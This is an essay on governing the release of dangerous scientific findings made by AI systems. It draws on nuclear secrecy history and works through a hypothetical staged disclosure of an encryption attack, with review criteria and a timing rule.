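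*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat such restrictions under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect text that a person makes with a language model as that person's own speech, partly because readers have a right to receive it. They doubt that judges would recognise the model as a speaker. On this view, a government could stop someone publishing an AI-written weapon design only by meeting the test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Judge Warren's ruling against *The Progressive* is the only decision to apply that test to born secrets, and it does not bind other courts.

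Mark and Scher think the weights of a model probably lack this protection, because they are instructions to a machine, whereas a training algorithm is something engineers read and discuss. They rely on a 1990s dispute over encryption software that never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open. If they are right, the government could more easily restrict a model that can design weapons than suppress a design that someone is about to publish.

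### A secrecy law for AI research

Mark and Scher also consider a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act that would let agencies classify AI research methods. They think existing law gives no agency this power, so Congress would have to grant it. Courts would then presume a ban on publication unconstitutional unless the government had hard evidence of danger. In the nuclear cases, the government could cite the destruction bombs had caused, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

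Slow rulemaking is another difficulty. Federal agencies usually need White House review and public comment before they issue a rule, and further approval before they collect the same information from ten or more people. Mark and Scher say that approval can take 208 days, though the stages they list add up to 268. By contrast, OpenAI published its wave proof eight days after finding it. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this procedure, which would let them issue rules faster but make it harder for outsiders to challenge the rules before they took effect.

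Mark and Scher are more confident about licensing models before release. An agency could require a safety case, as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear reactors, provided that it had clear standards, decided quickly, had to justify any refusal and allowed appeals to a court. The Supreme Court has upheld restrictions on speech to prevent future harm, including a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. Critics could reply that safety tests examine what a model writes, and that changing a model to pass them is a form of censorship. Mark and Scher accept that it is hard to distinguish a model's speech from its conduct.

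Howard Morland, whose article was the subject of the *Progressive* case, made a broader objection in a law review in 2005. He argued that the "born secret" doctrine prevents discussion of how the government uses nuclear weapons as well as how it makes them, and so removes from free debate the one policy that has put the nation's survival at risk. A similar law for AI could hide the evidence METR was trying to make public about how fast laboratories are automating their own research.

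Mark and Scher suggest that the "born secret" doctrine may have helped keep nuclear weapons from non-state groups. That record is weak support for applying the doctrine to AI, because a group that knew every nuclear secret would still have needed fissile material. Mark and Scher themselves say that the barriers to AI development are much lower, and they expect enforcement to be extremely difficult when people can share research, and even develop AI, on personal computers.

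### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a finding helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could use it. For defenders, they also consider whether a remedy exists, how many more people would look for one, and how hard it would be to put into effect.

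| Finding | Possible defence | Putting it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Often automatic |
| A way to derive a building's master key | Replacing the whole lock system | Slow and costly, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment | Depends on the virus |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate protection from the bomb | Knowing how to enrich uranium does not help to build a shelter |
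| How to imitate a person's voice | Partly, by detecting fakes | May require monitoring calls or changing habits |

Openness is easiest to justify for software flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that an automated system had found 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could let an intruder gain greater control of a machine. The list would be useful to criminals, but the same system had also generated patches. Openness is much harder to justify in nuclear engineering. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping either to protect itself. They add that the spread of weapons can also deter attacks.

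"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) concludes that AI research probably has less defensive value than research on software flaws, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice, that cannot be patched. The paper deals mostly with AI as a tool for imitation, so its conclusion does not automatically extend to a chemical or mathematical finding made by AI, but its questions about whether publication helps attackers more than defenders still apply.

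One view is that a publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but not discover it, a position called the "Goldilocks zone". This fits the history of the Smyth Report, which probably offered more to France and China than to the Soviet Union.

Capable AI could move both edges of the zone. A model can explain a difficult paper to people who could not follow it alone, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI linked to automated laboratories may let untrained people bypass practical skills that once took years to learn. AI could also help more groups make a discovery themselves, and they would then learn less from its publication.

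Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a laboratory may as well publish because another soon will. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The Tolman Committee similarly refused to count the impossibility of keeping information secret as a separate reason to release it. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework covers only security, however, whereas six of the committee's eight reasons to publish concerned the advance of science and technology.

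### What researchers take from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. She sorts them into early attempts to control the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The planned release of information is not one of her categories, although several of the works discuss secrecy.

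Researchers disagree about the value of secrecy. Katja Grace judged in 2015 that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success, though it probably helped later censorship develop. Toby Ord is more sceptical. Since Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, he expects AI laboratories to leak their key ideas and rivals to stay close behind. He concludes that nobody should postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will provide time for it later. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

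Ord's warning is a sound guide to planning, since a laboratory cannot know in advance whether it has a spy like Klaus Fuchs. But as a general account of secrecy, it relies too much on the Soviet case, as the Defense Science Board's task force did in 1970.

Critics of the comparison say that AI is software with countless uses, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger. Hatz replies that differences can be instructive too, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit, since any mismatch counts in its favour. The number of people who must agree seems especially important for the release of findings. After 1942 one government could decide what American bomb scientists published. Several companies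 can now make the same discovery, which is closer to the position in 1939, when Joliot's refusal was enough to end Szilard's pact.

### Open science with AI scientists

Tomašev and colleagues consider future AI systems that plan and carry out research with little supervision. They doubt that unconditional openness can survive in fields such as virus engineering, where a dangerous finding may spread irreversibly before anyone has a defence. They propose "structured access", under which researchers could use the most sensitive systems only through monitored online services, after verifying their identity, and the operator could revoke their access at once. Because data and algorithms are easy to copy, they would base enforcement on the large computers that such systems need.

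This would control the AI system, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and limit how many people could produce a dangerous finding, but it would not settle when an existing finding should become public. The Tolman classes at least included a condition for releasing restricted information, though a vague one.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access concentrates power and may slow the search for countermeasures. They also fear that governments will treat discoveries as strategic assets and divide science along national lines, so that each country repeats the others' expensive failures. As a partial remedy, they suggest that countries exchange vetted insights while keeping the underlying data at home. But the vetting could fall behind. The Department of Energy fell decades behind in reviewing papers written by people, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that AI could produce more knowledge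 than scientists can carefully review, even within their own fields.

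## Planning the staged release of a finding made by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they gave no date or condition for publishing them later. No AI laboratory appears to have previously announced that it was keeping a scientific result secret because of the harm it could do.

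Nuclear history suggests what such terms might look like. In a hypothetical case, an AI system at a private company finds a faster attack on a widely used encryption method. Criminals and foreign governments could use the attack to read private messages. A safe replacement exists, but most organisations have yet to install it, so the company decides to release the finding in stages. Its plan is an illustration based on the historical record, but nobody has adopted it and its numbers are invented.

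### The record and the criteria

The company first writes a complete record and restricts access to it. The record covers what the researchers asked the AI system to do, what it tried, what it found, how they checked the result and how much computing they used. Smyth likewise wrote a full draft before anyone cut it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping an AI scientist's full reasoning, intermediate data and code, at least for a time, so that people can look for errors or fraud.

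The record of a dangerous finding is also evidence of how hard it was to discover. If the system succeeded only after months of failed attempts, rivals may not find the attack for some time. If it succeeded on its second attempt, the company should assume that others will find the attack soon or already have it.

Like Smyth's draft, the company's record has the drawback of holding all the secrets in one place. The company can keep it on computers with no network connection and log everyone who reads it.

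The company should already have its release criteria by this point. In 1945 officials were still tightening the three-part release test after Smyth had finished his text. Once a company has a finding, everyone involved can see which version of the rules would suit them. The criteria also need clearer grammar than those of 1945, whose "and" and "or" people still read in two ways. The company might write:

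- Defenders or researchers need this part of the finding.
- This part would not enable a competent person, using an AI model that anyone can buy, to attack systems that still rely on the old encryption.
- The company publishes a part early only if both statements are true.

Unlike the Army's guides of 1946, these criteria can be public, because they reveal nothing about any particular attack.

### Four parts, each with a condition

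The company then divides the finding into the four layers of knowledge used earlier for the bomb and gives each layer a class modelled on the Tolman classes.

| Part | In the example | Class | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A faster attack exists, and certain systems need replacing | Release now | Advice on replacements is ready, or 30 days have passed |
| Route | The idea behind the attack | Release later | The timing rule is satisfied |
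| Details | The full method and the evidence that it works | Release later | The timing rule is satisfied, and essential services such as hospitals have moved to the replacement |
| Practical skill | Working software and the AI system's logs | Do not release at present | Hardly anyone still relies on the old encryption |

Tolman's committee made the release of its middle class of information depend on someone's estimate of the risk of war. The company's conditions for release are easier to check, because people can measure how many systems have changed their encryption.

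Anthropic handled two cryptographic findings very differently within a week. On 30 November it published papers about attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the work weakened the mathematics behind two standards only slightly. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. It also needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group called the scale "galactic".

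Under the example's criteria, the company would publish those papers at once, because researchers needed them to judge the new standards and no criminal could use them. The weaknesses announced on 5 December are in cryptography that people already use, which is a good reason to hold back the methods, but outsiders can't check that decision as they can the decision to publish the papers.

Classifying a part correctly is difficult when other people can build on it. OpenAI published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October as a result in pure computer science. Within five weeks, CIRG was referring to attacks on lattice cryptography that used the disproof, though they were only slightly faster than earlier attacks. Reviewers therefore need to consider what a capable reader could build from a result, as well as what its authors used it for.

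### Who reviews the decision

Smyth and Tolman helped write the criteria for the report and then applied them. The company should instead name independent reviewers before it has anything to show them. A standards body, a university and a group representing users might each nominate one or two.

CIRG shows that outside experts can work quickly. Anthropic sent its lattice results to several of them on 16 November, and the group published its assessment two weeks later. Its members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, so they did not have to rely on the company's figure. They also urged AI laboratories to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. The company's restricted record would contain all of this.

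In the example, the reviewers can read the whole record, publish their disagreements and report roughly how much the company is withholding. They also decide whether secrecy continues past a deadline, a power that METR did not have at Anthropic and AGMAI does not have over the companies it advises. The company would have to give up this power by contract in advance, because it will be much less willing once it has a finding it wants to keep secret.

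### One statement, in one version

The company next publishes a baseline statement. In it, the company says which systems to replace, what to replace them with and how urgently. It also says that it is withholding the method, names the reviewers and gives the date of the next decision. Like the Smyth Report, the statement limits what employees and officials may discuss and gives them something to tell reporters.

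Without a plan for staged release, rumours can spread, as they did in late November 2026. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had important results relevant to codebreaking. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes how Elon Musk and others spread the story until it became a rumour about one particular breakthrough, while the companies did not comment.

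On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised its users to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The NSA protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. It mentioned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not identify the systems.

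Experts soon tried to fill in the missing information. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected early reactions. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the advisory's wording which family of systems was probably affected and which might be safe for a while. He also reasoned that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because AI companies had reported it and nobody had mentioned progress in quantum hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI have not confirmed his conclusions.

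If Valsorda was right, the vague wording hid little from specialists and left everyone else unsure what to replace. The company in the example would do better to name the affected systems. Naming them narrows the search for attackers, but defenders cannot act without that information. Before publishing, the reviewers should give the draft to someone who has not seen the secret and ask how much of it they can deduce.

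All versions of the statement must match. Readers can compare versions online in seconds and archives keep old pages, so a missing sentence would stand out even more than the one Groves cut from the Smyth Report. The company should check the press release, technical notice, translations and private briefings against one another. It should date its corrections and add to the text instead of deleting from it. If a sensitive sentence gets out, the company should, to be safe, assume hostile readers have it and make the repairs earlier than planned.

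Finally, secrecy needs an expiry date. In the example, the reviewers reconsider the decision every month, and again whenever someone puts a comparable AI model on sale. After a year, the company must publish unless a majority of the reviewers vote publicly, with reasons, to extend the secrecy. The one-year limit comes from the Defense Science Board's 1970 advice on vital information and is a reasonable starting point for an attack that AI found.

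The company should also disclose the date of its discovery by the time it publishes the method. Exact dates might help a rival guess which generation of model was good enough, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding theirs. But without the dates, outsiders can't judge whether a company waited too long.

### A rule for choosing the month

The company can use a simple rule to decide when to publish the route. It withholds the attack for another month while

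h × S(t) × U(t) > b

The four quantities are:

- h, the monthly harm if the attack is published while every system is exposed
- S(t), the chance after t months that no hostile party has secretly found it
- U(t), the share of systems still exposed
- b, the monthly cost of silence.

The left side is the estimated extra harm from publishing this month instead of next month. Publication does less harm if attackers already have the method or if few systems are still vulnerable. The right side is the harm from withholding the finding. For instance, researchers cannot look for related weaknesses, and organisations may delay repairs because they don't believe a warning without evidence.

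Suppose h is 40 and b is 10, in any unit of harm. S and U both start at 1. Each month S falls by 5% of its current value and U falls by 0.1. After six months S is about 0.74 and U is 0.4, so the left side is about 11.8 and the company waits. After seven months the left side is about 8.4, which is less than 10, so the company publishes.

If S falls by 15% a month instead, the left side drops from about 12.5 at month 4 to 8.9 at month 5, so the company publishes in month 5. The company gains less by waiting as it becomes more likely that others have the attack.

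Only the ratio of h to b matters. With these numbers, the company publishes once S × U is below a quarter. If S falls 5% a month, doubling h delays publication from month 7 to month 9, and halving h brings it forward to month 4. Someone who can estimate the harm only to within a factor of two can still get a useful range of publication dates from the rule.

The speed of repair matters more. A repair rate of ten points a month is fast for encryption, because organisations build it into millions of devices and programs. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, do not plan to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. The table gives the month of publication for slower repairs, with h still at 40 and b at 10.

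| Monthly fall in S | U falls 10 points a month | U falls 2 points a month | Nobody repairs anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Month 7 | Month 19 | Month 28 |
| 15% | Month 5 | Month 8 | Month 9 |

The last column roughly shows what happens if the company says nothing, since few people will replace a system they think is safe. With S falling slowly, an early baseline statement can therefore bring publication of the method forward by well over a year.

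The same column shows the rule's worst fault, which is that it treats publication as harmless once somebody hostile has found the attack. With S falling by 15% a month, the company would publish at month 9 because somebody hostile probably had the attack already, even though every system was still exposed. But a foreign intelligence service that uses an attack quietly against a few targets does much less damage than every criminal in the world using it at once. Reviewers should therefore refuse to publish while U is high, whatever the value of S.

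Counting exposed systems also misses messages that people have already sent. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now in the hope of reading them later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A bank that changes its encryption in month 3 protects its future messages but not copies that someone stored in month 2. The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so U may never reach zero. If U stopped falling at 40%, publication in the first example would slip from month 7 to month 10.

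h also changes over time. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected attacks to improve. An attack that costs millions of dollars to run when the company finds it might be cheap by month 7. Some systems also matter far more than others, so a single hospital network may deserve more weight than a thousand online shops.

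Publishing could frighten people into making repairs, which is a reason to release sooner. But a company that waits can still publish later, and it cannot take back a finding once it is published. The rule includes neither effect, so the reviewers should use it to question a proposed delay, not to make the final decision.

### Fifteen scientists or one person with an AI agent

The 1945 benchmark was 15 scientists working in a college laboratory for a year, or 15 person-years. Two codebreaking records from September 2026 show why that number needs revising.

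RSA is an encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. Researchers measure progress on a public set of challenge numbers. According to *Integer Factoring Records*, six specialists set the previous record in February 2020 by splitting a 250-digit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) quotes their account of the work, which took tens of thousands of machines a few months. It used about 2,700 core-years of computing, or the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years.

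Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored a 260-digit number, and Cook (2026) reported it the same day in *New RSA number factored*. Lu worked with Devin, an AI coding agent made by his employer, Cognition. Weis (2026), an Anthropic researcher, then published the factors of a 270-digit number in *RSA-896*. He had found them with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September. He ran the calculation on idle graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

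Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts Weis's effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out at roughly 1,100 GPUs running without a break. One person with an AI agent had therefore replaced a team of six, but needed far more computing power than a college laboratory would normally have free. (A GPU-year and a core-year are different amounts of work, so the two totals do not show how much cheaper the calculation became.)

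These records are good evidence that AI has reduced the labour needed to turn a known method into a working attack. They are not a fair test of the whole benchmark, because the 1945 rule concerned discovery and neither man needed a new mathematical method. The agents adapted existing software, and Newsroom America describes Weis's achievement as coordinating computing capacity. Both men also worked at AI companies and had unusual skills and access. The keys normally used today are far longer, and Ivezic considers them still out of reach of ordinary computers.

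Other work that autumn came closer to discovery. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to attack an older type of key with fewer resources. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are stronger evidence still, because the companies found them separately within months. If a rival has a similar model and asks it similar questions, S may fall closer to 15% a month than 5%.

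A benchmark for 2026 might be whether one competent person could find the method within a month, using the best AI model on sale and a stated computing budget. Unlike Smyth and Tolman, the company can run its test, by giving a researcher who has not seen the finding those resources and recording the result. It has to repeat the test whenever a better model appears, because information that is hard to discover in January may be easy to discover by June, even if nobody leaks it.

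In 1945, passing the benchmark was a reason to publish, since outsiders would soon know the fact anyway and could do little with it. But anyone who discovers the encryption attack can use it, so if the test shows that discovery is easy, the company should warn people sooner and speed up the repairs. It may still have reason to withhold the method from people who have not found it.

### Filling in the missing parts

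AI also makes it harder to publish a document with the dangerous parts removed. In his blog post *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson gives a comic example from the days before Anthropic released its lattice papers. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers who had seen the results in advance, posted a hash of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can practically work backwards from the code, but anyone can guess a text and check whether its hash matches. Although the title was long and highly technical, Michael DeBono found it by using two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched.

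The hash made this easy because readers could use it to confirm the right answer. With most redactions, a reader never finds out whether a guess is correct. A Soviet engineer who guessed how the Americans made diffusion barriers would have had to build some to test the guess. As with the hash, someone who guesses the missing step in an attack on encryption can often check it, by running the attack on a small test case. An AI agent can check thousands of guesses this way.

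Before publishing the route, the company should therefore give the censored text to the best model it has, on its own secure computers, and ask it to fill in the missing details. If the model supplies them, releasing the route amounts to releasing the attack. The company should then treat the two rows of the table as one decision and apply the stricter of their conditions.

In 1945, censors could let Smyth reveal which production methods had worked because the details were hard to rediscover. When AI can easily work out such details, a company that finds a new attack may be able to safely reveal only that it exists. Shevlane and Dafoe described a slower form of this problem in 2020. They wrote that publishing research without code makes it harder for less capable attackers to apply, but that publication often leads to further work that makes it easier.

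### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear rival with a stolen design still needed uranium and factories, so a leak would have saved it some months. An attack on encryption requires nothing comparable. It may need a lot of computing power, but attackers can rent or steal that, and once someone writes working software, others can copy it. A leak could therefore give a criminal gang a working weapon the same day.

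People can replace a weak encryption method, which is a large advantage over the bomb. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The attack becomes less useful each month as organisations change over, so the need for secrecy eventually ends, although recorded messages remain a problem. No comparable repair ever made weapon designs safe to publish. The invented example is therefore a favourable case for staged release. With a recipe for a new virus, there might be no replacement to wait for, and U might never fall.

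A private company also lacks the legal powers that Groves had. It can sue an employee who breaks a contract, but it cannot prosecute anyone, and it has no authority over a competitor who makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a joint statement, but they acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. A single laboratory in another country could end the arrangement by publishing, as Joliot did in 1939.

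### The case against the plan

Critics could reasonably expect any such plan to produce too much secrecy. The company's reviewers would face the same incentives as nuclear officials, who had more to fear from releasing too much than from withholding too much. Automatic expiry helps, because reviewers must give signed reasons to prolong secrecy. It would help much less if they had hundreds of findings to consider. If dangerous results arrived as fast as OpenAI's mathematical ones did in September, a small panel would soon be renewing most of them unread. A company should therefore use the plan only for a few serious cases.

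A company may also withhold a finding out of self-interest. It can call a result dangerous in order to keep it from competitors, or announce that it has a terrifying secret in order to advertise its model. Independent reviewers who have read the full record can expose both. But they can do nothing about findings the company never shows them, and a contract with the company is a weak guarantee that it will show them everything. The critics are largely right on this point, although concealment would be riskier if employees could report directly to the reviewers.

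Delaying the publication of a working attack by five months can be worthwhile even if capable adversaries find it in the sixth, provided that people use the time to replace their systems. If they do not, the objection that delay is futile becomes much stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument against banning the research, but it does not show that a company should publish a working attack on the day it finds one.

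Telling a government first creates a different danger, because an agency that intercepts foreign messages might want the weakness to remain and press the company to stay silent. In December 2026 the NSA publicly urged people to move to safer encryption, which suggests that it put protection ahead of interception in this case, though it might not always do so. The company can reduce the risk by telling a standards body at the same time and by setting the 30-day limit on the baseline statement in advance, but a government order would be hard to refuse.

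Staged release also gives an advantage to those who hear first. Some companies received private briefings before the public knew what to do, including the internet company Cloudflare, as its head, Matthew Prince, confirmed. Tsai quotes a report that, hours after the NSA's warning, four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses. Anyone with a private briefing could have done the same days earlier. Companies that run essential systems do need some advance warning so they can prepare repairs for everyone else. The fairest arrangement is to keep the time between private and public warnings short, publish the names of those briefed, and forbid them to trade on the information.
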